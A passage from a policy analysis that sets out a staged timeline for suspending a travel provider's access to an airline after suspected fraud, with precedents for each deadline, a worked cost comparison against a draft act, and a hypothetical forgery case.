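| Monday, 17:30 | A new reviewer examines the facts | Precedent for a quick review: five days for a grounded pilot. The same-day deadline and the check of the facts are illustrations |
| Monday, 17:30 | The provider gets limited access | Illustration |
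| Wednesday, 17:30 | The airline must show a probable fault or restore full access | Illustration |
| Friday of the second week | Any remaining suspension ends unless an outsider extends it | Precedent for the time limit: ten business days for a halt in share trading. The outsider is an illustration |
| Day 30 | An outsider hears any remaining dispute | Precedent: 30 days for a pilot's hearing. A binding decision against a private company is an illustration |
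| Day 60 | Final decision | Precedent: 60 days for a pilot's whole case |

At $20,000 a day, the eight-hour suspension costs the provider about $6,700, and two days of limited access cost another $8,000, for a total of about $14,700. Under a rule that compensates only for delay, the provider would get nothing, because the airline met every deadline. If the provider thought the airline should have recognised the tour operator, it could complain to the outsider. Under the draft act, a travel site that rejected the same records could have kept the agent out for the whole cure period, at a cost of $280,000. The FTC would have had no deadline after that.

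Suppose instead that the provider had been helping the thieves and had forged the tour operator's approvals. Limited access would have let them steal about $2,000 by Wednesday, when the banks reported more fraud. The airline could then suspend the provider again with much better evidence, and the police would know from the signed statement whom to ask about the forgeries.
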